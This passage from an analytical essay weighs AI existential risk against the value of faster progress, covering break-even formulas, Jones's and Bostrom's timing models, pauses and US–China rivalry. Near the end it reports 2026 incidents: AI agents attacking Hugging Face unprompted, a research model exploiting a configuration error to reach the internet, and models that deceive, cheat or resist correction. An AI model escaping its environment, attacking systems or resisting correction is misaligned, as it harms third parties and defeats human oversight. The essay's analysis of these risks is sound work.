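With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, so the yearly transition hazard could rise with almost the fifth power of speed and going faster would still be safer. I put little weight on this result. It assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses does. Protective equipment doesn't work that way, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

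### How much AI risk could a shorter journey offset?

Suppose that without advanced AI humanity would need another 300 years to reach safety, at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year. The cumulative hazard, X, would be 0.3, and the chance of survival would be e^(−0.3), or 74%. If AI doubled the pace of progress and the annual hazard stayed the same, reaching safety would take 150 years and the chance of survival would be 86%.

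But AI brings a risk of its own. If it is a one-off risk p at the moment of building the technology, the chance of survival with AI is (1 − p) × 86%. This equals 74% when p is about 14%. Below that, AI lowers the total risk, and above it AI raises the total. In general,

break-even risk = 1 − e^(−yearly hazard × years saved)

The answer is very sensitive to both inputs. The two lower hazards in the table come from adding the tournament's figures for nuclear war and pandemics and spreading the totals over the years to 2100.

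| Yearly hazard without AI | Break-even if AI saves 10 years | Break-even if AI saves 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 0.02% (experts) | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.1% (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, close to Ord) | 1% | 14% |

The case for building AI depends on how dangerous it is compared with everything else, so people who think the world is fairly safe should be harder to persuade that it needs AI for protection. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at only 0.38%, but that is more than twice their break-even figure even if AI saves 150 years. The experts' estimate of 3% is almost exactly equal to their break-even figure. Ord is far more worried about AI than either group, yet only his figures support building it, with a 10% risk from AI against a break-even of about 13%.

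The 150-year figure is invented, and most of the result depends on it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a sudden leap of ten years would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. An AI that delivered such a leap would be worth it on these grounds only if its one-off risk were below about 1.1%. An AI that took humanity straight to permanent safety could carry a risk of up to 35%.

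The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the hazard at each level of technology, though Aschenbrenner worries that AI will help people design bioweapons. If AI doubled the hazard at each level while halving the time spent there, the total risk would not fall.

### Nobody sets the world's safety policy

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argues that having a planner choose safety on behalf of humanity assumes away nearly all of the problem. He says a planner who weighed consumption against danger for everyone would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared for a coronavirus after SARS. Buck, another forum user, quoted Shulman's comment under leopold's post.

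Governments bear all the disadvantages of their restraint but share the benefit with the rest of the world. They also fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear, because a rich country can afford a larger arsenal. Shulman adds that if people solved these problems of conflict and bargaining, they could have both high consumption and very low risk.

Suppose each government in the 2024 model counts only 4% of the worldwide benefit of its restraint, roughly the American share of world population. With the values from the simulation, governments would start paying for safety more than a century later than the ideal planner does. By then the hazard would have passed 1.5% a year, over eight times the peak in the original simulation, and humanity would have had only about an even chance of surviving that long. The Kuznets curve would still turn down eventually if humanity survived.

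Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Growth makes people more willing to pay for safety, and any policy that responds to their wishes at all will reflect this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar exception for lack of coordination, and considers a case in which AI systems rather than people end up in charge. If developers fix those systems' values before anyone realises that consumption raises the risk, there may be no one able to spend more on safety.

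Shulman's objection seems to me the most damaging one to the Kuznets curve, because an arms race can last as long as the rivalry behind it. It does less to weaken the simpler point about state risk, because badly governed countries also benefit from spending fewer years at a dangerous level of technology if a safer one lies ahead. But without the curve, there is much less reason to believe that a safer level lies ahead. Poor coordination is also not an argument for stagnation, since the same governments would still have to manage nuclear weapons and pathogens if technology stopped advancing.

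### Speeding up only the protection

Even if progress as a whole makes the world safer, speeding up only the parts that protect people should make it safer still. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*. Vaccines, disease surveillance and secure software would move ahead of the tools for making pathogens and breaking into computers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that backing vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more against pandemics than any change in the overall pace. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, similarly suggests that people could flatten the curve by spending a larger share on safety while leaving growth alone.

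In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how an AI company could divide its computing power to reduce the risk of an irreversible loss of human control. The company initially uses 50% of its computers to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan assumes that the risk at full speed is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not his own estimate. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the risk to 51% without delaying any AI model. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months that the analysis covers.

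These results depend on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which Gan says nobody has ever measured. The two kinds of research can also be hard to tell apart. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a tool that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. The proposal is most convincing for protections with no obvious offensive use, such as better ventilation or stockpiles of masks. Countries that give up AI can pursue these protections as well as those that don't.

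### Is AI mostly a transition risk?

How well the case for speed applies to AI depends on the kind of risk AI poses. If the danger comes from building the first system more capable than people, building it sooner does not reduce the risk, and waiting gives researchers time to prepare. If the danger comes from the continued existence of such systems, because each month gives them or their users another opportunity to do harm, then spending longer at a dangerous level increases the total risk.

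Jones models AI as Russian roulette, which makes it a pure transition risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that state risk and transition risk contribute equally, and explains that slowing down adds months of state risk without changing the transition risk. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39, half from each source. If a company took twice as long and learned nothing in the meantime, the cumulative risk would rise to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 88%.

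Delay therefore helps only if people use it to make AI safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard of every later system to 36% of what it would have been. A year's pause at the start, while systems are still fairly weak, would then lower the 75% to about 39%, ignoring the small risk during the pause. This reduction comes entirely from the assumed effect of the research.

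AI probably involves both kinds of risk. Some of the AI agents behind the 2026 break-ins were still in training or testing, so developing a system can be dangerous in itself. And once a capable model's files are public, nobody can recall them, so the danger from misuse continues until defences catch up.

The other risks in the baseline limit how long it is worth delaying AI. Suppose AI would immediately end all other existential risks, which is the assumption most favourable to building it soon. If the chance of catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay carries about a 1% chance of such a catastrophe. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5% for the risk from AI should accept the delay if it would bring that risk below about 4%. For someone who shares Alexander's estimate of 33%, a reduction to 32% is enough. If the chance of catastrophe from other causes is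 0.02% a year, as the tournament experts estimate, the chance over ten years is only 0.2%.

If the existential risk without advanced AI is 0.1% a year, a 150-year delay would carry a 14% risk. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%, such a delay would increase the total risk even if it made AI perfectly safe. The dangers of stagnation are therefore a serious argument against giving up advanced AI permanently, but a weak argument against taking several more years to develop it, if developers spend those years on safety.

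## How much AI risk would faster progress justify?

The comparison so far has counted only humanity's chance of survival. People also want AI because it might make them richer and cure their diseases, and they might accept some added risk for those benefits. Jones points out that American agencies already make similar trades, valuing a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe to make a bridge or a highway. He and several others have used similar reasoning to estimate how much extinction risk faster progress would justify.

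### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. (A journal published the paper in 2024.) Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

yearly chance of extinction × v < growth rate

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a 40-year-old's life is valued at $10 million and they might live another 40 years, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

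If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the expected loss from using it for another year is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% growth it brings, so society should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, and society should never start using it. Jones made up both extinction risks, and nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to tell whether it is 1% or 2%.

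Richer people have more to lose, so v rises as the economy grows. With a 1% chance of extinction, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, the γ in the interest-rate formula. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

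| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

All three values of γ are common in economics, and they lead to very different policies. Jones told his San Francisco audience that he would never take a one in three chance of killing everyone, and concluded that logarithmic utility does not describe his preferences.

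### A worked trade-off

Jones's other model treats the danger as a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, with some immediate chance of extinction, or does without it for good. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which both choices have the same expected value:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

The value of a future depends on v, on γ and on two other quantities:

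- g is the growth rate of consumption.
- r is the effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which the future counts for less. It combines impatience with the chance of dying, and subtracts the birth rate.

With logarithmic utility,

value = v ÷ r + g ÷ r²

and with γ = 2,

value = (v + 1) ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

Take r = 2%, v = 6 and growth of 10% a year with AI instead of 2% without it. With logarithmic utility, the future is worth 300 + 50 = 350 without AI and 300 + 250 = 550 with it. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 350 ÷ 550, or about 36%. With γ = 2, the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is about 5%. (With γ = 3 it is about 2%. Jones's spoken figures in San Francisco were lower, at 2% for γ = 2 and half a percent for γ = 3.)

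The figure for γ = 2 is low because well-being then has a ceiling. In the example's units, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption would be worth 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also move people toward that ceiling without the risk from AI. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption tomorrow would therefore justify a risk of only about 7%. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

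The answer also depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI raises growth only from 2% to 2.5%, as Cowen expects, the highest acceptable risk falls to 3.4% with logarithmic utility and to under 1% with γ = 2. Someone who shares Cowen's forecast and thinks AI has at least a 5% chance of causing extinction therefore can't justify the risk by income gains alone.

Income also affects how much risk a person should accept. Someone with γ = 2 who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of about 10%, twice the American figure, because extra consumption is worth more to them and they have less to lose.

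### If AI removed other dangers

The example has so far assumed that a world without AI is perfectly safe. If that world instead faces an existential hazard that AI would remove, the discount rates differ. A yearly chance of extinction affects the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate, so r is 2% with AI and 2% plus the hazard without it.

| Yearly hazard that AI would remove | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
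|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 5% |
| 0.02% (tournament experts) | 37% | 6% |
| 0.1% (close to Ord) | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 25% |

With a hazard of 0.5%, the future without AI is worth only 272 with logarithmic utility and 257.8 with γ = 2, which gives the figures in the last row. The change matters most for cautious people. They care little about extra consumption, so an AI that only made them richer would benefit them little, but one that kept them alive would be worth a substantial risk.

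All these numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that AI removes the hazard is generous. AI would have to end the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics immediately and permanently, without adding any lasting danger of its own. If AI left the 0.5% hazard in place, the highest acceptable risk would drop back to 32% with logarithmic utility and 5% with γ = 2. A hazard of 0.5% a year is also very high, since it adds up to a 39% chance of extinction within a century. Ord's estimates for man-made risks other than AI come to about 9%.

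### Longer lives

Jones gets a similar result without any outside danger, by supposing that AI improves medicine. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in his model doubles from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 5% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 2% to 27% with γ = 3.

Medical progress counts for so much because its benefit, like the danger from AI, is measured in lives. People weigh a chance of dying from AI against a chance of dying from cancer or heart disease, and neither is subject to the limit on how much consumption can improve a life. Jones had thought he would accept a risk of half a percent, and was surprised that his own preferences seemed to allow a one in four chance once the benefits included longer lives.

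Cowen expects far more from medicine than from growth, so his case for going ahead with AI would have to rest on lower mortality. But the human bottlenecks he describes would delay that benefit, whereas Jones's calculation assumes that the death rate halves on the day society adopts AI.

A risk below the highest acceptable level can still be far too high if society could cheaply reduce it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's income per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. He guesses that the world spends about $1 billion a year on AI safety and thinks $100 billion would be easy to justify, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

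### Risk aversion above and below one

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, two economists, examine the same choice in *The Economics of p(doom)* but let the danger arrive later. In their scenarios, AI systems take over the main decisions in the economy. These systems might have harmful aims from the start. They might also start with good aims but resist correction when circumstances change or people learn that the aims were mistaken. The chance of catastrophe is then

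chance that such AI arrives × chance that it takes over × (chance of bad aims + chance of good aims × chance that it resists correction)

If each of these is an even chance, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25), or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this case "radically agnostic", and Cowen describes his own position in almost the same words. Refusing to favour any answer therefore doesn't lead to a small number here, although dividing the story into different steps would change the result.

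They compare the value of futures with and without AI for relative risk aversion of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even explosive growth can't make up for much risk. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and, if nobody could eliminate it, might prefer to have no such AI. When risk aversion is 1 or below, well-being has no ceiling, so the gains from explosive growth can outweigh the expected loss from extinction, though the planner would still pay a large amount for safety.

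Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, because most estimates for individuals fall there. That supports the more cautious answer, but the estimates describe how people respond to ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people value a fiftyfold rise in consumption, let alone how a whole species trades it against extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory", and suggest that evolution may have made people more averse to a danger that could kill everyone at once than to the same chance of dying individually, because a group can survive scattered deaths by having children.

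### Does faster science pay?

The gains from science are better documented than the gains from future AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the past benefits of science with forecasts of the harm it may soon make possible. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

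He considers biological harm. He supposes that at some point scientific knowledge lets many more people engineer dangerous viruses, and the yearly risk jumps. Faster science brings the benefits sooner, but also the jump in risk. He leaves out the danger from AI systems themselves, partly because companies outside academic science drive most progress in AI.

If civilisation is certain to survive, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year. By Jones's figure, that is roughly half the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic every year. Forecasts from the tournament compared earlier with Ord's estimates are far below this level. Its experts gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Even if such a pandemic killed 10% of humanity, the expected toll would average about 0.014% a year.

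Accounting for the possible end of civilisation changes the result. If the future is worth V years of present well-being, the expected loss each year is that year's chance of losing the future multiplied by V. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, this is 1% of a year's well-being if V is 100, and a whole year's if V is 10,000. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, someone who trusts the experts should not speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would reach the same conclusion only if they placed an enormous value on the future.

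Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. His result is useful for AI because it shows that even terrible disasters, if they fall short of an existential catastrophe, are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of faster progress. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the small chance of an existential catastrophe and the value of what would be lost, and there is hardly any evidence about either.

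AI could also affect this trade-off by producing good defences. If those defences would arrive on the same date however fast academic biology advanced, faster biology would only lengthen the period in which attackers had the advantage.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares AI with a baseline in which everyone now alive is going to die. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore likens superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

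His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, x could still be as high as 33%.

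The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy, and the calculation assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The calculation also allows only two choices, to launch immediately or never.

His next model lets people wait while research makes AI safer. Delay is then worthwhile as long as the risk at launch is above

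(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful one, and s is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. With m₀ at 2.5%, m₁ at 0.07% and a risk that falls by a tenth of itself each year, the threshold is about 19%. At that point another year of research removes about 2 percentage points of risk, which is roughly what another year of ordinary deaths costs. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

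| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is longest when research makes slow but steady progress. If research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting the future by 3% a year generally lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life count for much less. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. With a 50% initial risk that never falls, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

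Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He advises developers to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models the effect of tests that can reveal how dangerous a system is. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

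A 17% chance of killing everyone is still very high, and it is acceptable in the model only because everyone counted in it would otherwise die within decades. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Counting future generations

The most obvious objection is that extinction would also keep all future generations from existing. Jones includes future people but discounts their well-being. At a discount rate of 2% a year, well-being a century from now counts about 14% as much as well-being today. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he concedes that many people would disagree.

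Bostrom's timing depends heavily on leaving out future people. Suppose, as in his table, that the initial risk from AI is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should replace the ordinary death rate with the risk of extinction without AI. If that risk is 0.1% a year and AI would end it, the AI risk at which launching becomes the best choice falls from 19% to about 0.9%, and the best wait grows from 8 months to about 29 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be right if they reduced existential risk.

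In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor to support acceleration and ignore everything the calculation left out. One reply was that a person-affecting view could be part of a more complicated ethics, and so deserves study by itself. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does little to support using the 97% figure to argue for haste.

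Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the effective discount rate in the worked trade-off falls from 2% to 0.1%, with γ = 2. If the world without AI is safe, the highest acceptable risk drops from 5% to about 0.5%. But if that world carries a 0.5% yearly hazard that only AI can remove, the highest acceptable risk rises from 25% to 84%, because almost all of the future would be lost anyway. For someone who cares about distant generations, the assumed level of risk without AI therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation. The 84% figure assumes that the hazard would otherwise last forever, and it would be far lower if governments could gradually reduce the hazard without AI.

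### Who agreed to the operation?

Most people will have no say in when a company launches superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) argues that it is rational for selfish actors to accept larger risks than would be right for humanity. Better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

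The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should favor an early launch more than younger people do, so Häggström's reaction shows how much support for acceleration depends on how large a person thinks the risk is and whether they think it is falling.

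Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should favour a launch once the risk is below about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

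Defenders of an early launch can also reply that delay imposes deaths without consent. If superintelligence would have cured a patient, a government that blocks it has made a choice on that patient's behalf. Unanimous consent is therefore impossible, but that doesn't make the two choices morally equal. Societies usually judge someone who exposes others to a new danger more harshly than someone who fails to rescue them. The reply is also no reason for a company to decide. Elected governments could set the acceptable risk, as they already do for bridges and medicines.

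Jones describes competition among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company's leader would like everyone to slow down but sees little point in stopping alone. He suggests taxing AI chips, perhaps at ten times their price, and spending the revenue on safety. He thinks China might agree to do the same because its leaders also want to survive.

### The value of waiting

Extinction is permanent, but a society that waits can still build AI later, so waiting has a value that a choice between now and never leaves out. Suppose, in the worked trade-off with γ = 2 and no other hazard, that the risk from AI is equally likely to be zero or 8%. The average is 4%, below the 5% limit, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But if five years of testing would reveal the true risk, it would be better still to wait and adopt AI only if the risk turned out to be zero. With these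 numbers, even a wait of more than twenty years would be worthwhile.

Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while its risk can still be lowered, and says his calculations apply once it can't. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden cases in which some pause was better than none.

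Bostrom replies that waiting isn't reversible for the people who die in the meantime, about 62 million a year at the present rate. A pause might also destroy the option it was supposed to preserve. A temporary ban could become permanent, or enforcing it could require a worldwide system of control that outlasts its purpose. Research might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance more abruptly afterwards.

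These dangers depend heavily on how and when a pause happens. Bostrom thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that this lead is currently a few months at most, much shorter than many of the waits in his tables. A longer pause would need government action, and he thinks the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

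## Is continued calm still an option?

Every proposal for a pause assumes that someone can carry it out. Cowen rejected that assumption in 2023. He argued that the calm would end anyway, so he asked only what people would gain by leaving it.

That step combines three claims: that the technological calm will end whatever anyone does about AI, that rivals will build AI if America does not, and that governments cannot agree to hold back together. It depends mostly on the third claim. If governments could agree, rivals would have less reason to race, and without a race it is much less clear what would end the calm.

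### What would end the calm without AI?

Cowen is confident only that the technological half of the calm is ending, and he gives AI as the cause. Yet a few paragraphs later he writes that both halves, including American dominance, are going to end anyway. For technology, this assumes that AI development will go ahead, which is the decision he is trying to defend.

The argument for building AI is stronger if someone else is certain to build it, which is Cowen's point about China. Upheaval could also come from something other than AI. Mowshowitz thinks this already happened in March 2020, when Covid changed daily life faster than the Black Death or the Second World War did, and almost entirely for the worse. A war over Taiwan could be another such shock. These examples support Cowen's view that nobody can count on calm. But they favour building AI only if AI would help people through a pandemic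 or a war, and how much it would help may depend on how carefully developers build it.

### An inevitable change can still come slowly

Mowshowitz agreed in 2023 that the calm could not last, and had no hope of preventing even the next version of GPT, but he rejected Cowen's conclusion. He responded to the comparison with an aeroplane that might be unable to land by arguing that if everyone has to board some plane eventually, that is a reason to work on aeroplane safety first.

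Aschenbrenner makes the same point with Covid. By his account, Germany's health minister said in March 2020 that the country need not act because the virus was no cause for worry, then said about two days later that it need not act because the virus was inevitable. Most people did eventually catch it, but it mattered a great deal whether they caught it before or after the vaccines arrived.

He therefore thinks that "stasis or plunge" leaves out the most useful options. One is an alignment version of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. It would spend billions of dollars to get the best machine-learning researchers working on alignment, and private donors or companies could run it. AI companies would also let independent auditors test each powerful new model before release. If the auditors found that a model could help build a bioweapon,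 or could copy itself across the internet and resist being shut down, the company would withhold it until it passed safety checks. Companies whose models showed no such abilities could continue at full speed.

Cowen has no obvious reason to oppose any of this, since he supports alignment research and has paid for some. But his reframed question can't help anyone choose between a careful programme and a reckless one, because both would give people something in return. Choosing between them requires estimating how much each would give and at what risk, and his agnosticism was meant to avoid those estimates.

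Amodei's essays show that someone can believe powerful AI is inevitable and still believe people can choose how to develop it. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Eight months later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In a further essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice.

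### What if a rival gets there first?

A country that slows down to reduce its own risk may hand the lead to a more careless one. Mowshowitz illustrated this with numbers he did not endorse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. If those are the only choices, America should build it first. He added that the risk would still be 50%, and that people who accept such a gamble should do so with heavy hearts.

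His example can be extended to include a delay. Suppose that waiting would reduce the American risk, but that China might take the lead in the meantime. Waiting lowers the total risk as long as

chance of losing the lead < (risk now − risk after waiting) ÷ (rival's risk − risk after waiting)

If a year's work would reduce the American risk from 50% to 40%, the limit is 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. If it would reduce the risk only to 49%, the limit is about 4%. Someone who also dreads a world run by the Chinese Communist Party should count a Chinese victory as worse than its 75% risk of death. Counting it as equal to a 90% risk would lower the 29% limit to 20%.

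So rivalry limits how long a country should slow down on its own, and the limit is tight if the extra time achieves little. But the formula treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If China is hurrying partly because America is, an American slowdown could also make China's programme safer. And an agreement between the two countries would directly reduce the chance of losing the lead.

Aschenbrenner takes the rivalry as seriously as Cowen does, and says that a country can use up its lead only once. For that reason he opposed the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. He argued that developers would have used the time to prepare a larger training run, so the pause would have delayed progress by much less than six months. He also thought that the alignment field was too small to make good use of the time, and that a false alarm would have made a later warning less credible. But he expected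 that a pause might become worthwhile, perhaps after an AI disaster on the scale of 9/11, or once tests produced credible evidence of an imminent threat.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time to study AI has become useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models available then to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

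He does not want China to use that year or two to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft. It is unclear how much time America could spare. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. But Bessent was defending the administration's export policy, and a country can be years behind in chips but not in models. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said that attackers were using them.

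### The companies stopped, briefly

In 2026 two leading companies showed that they could stop some of their work without a law or a treaty. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares the latest models for release. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

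OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

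These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but much weaker evidence that a company could stop for long. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, while Amodei wants a year or two. A company with a lead of a few months can pause for 25 days and still be ahead, and it has an obvious interest in repairing a system that its own agents can escape from. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. A harder test would be a pause that continued after a competitor had caught up.

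### An appeal to slow down, and a refusal

Amodei published his appeal on 12 September, with a link to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders checking that they do. He does not mean halting training. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

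His plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company and have nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do in some countries. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would accept them too.

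Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed Amodei, but his comments point to a much weaker policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

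Companies can adopt evaluators more easily than limits on pace. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks like a cartel. President Trump refused to give it. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

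Trump did accept some oversight. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit noted that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is close to the independent monitoring that Aschenbrenner proposed in 2023, although his version included a commitment to withhold a model that failed. An auditor can tell the public that a company is taking a dangerous risk, but the accord doesn't legally prevent the company from taking it.

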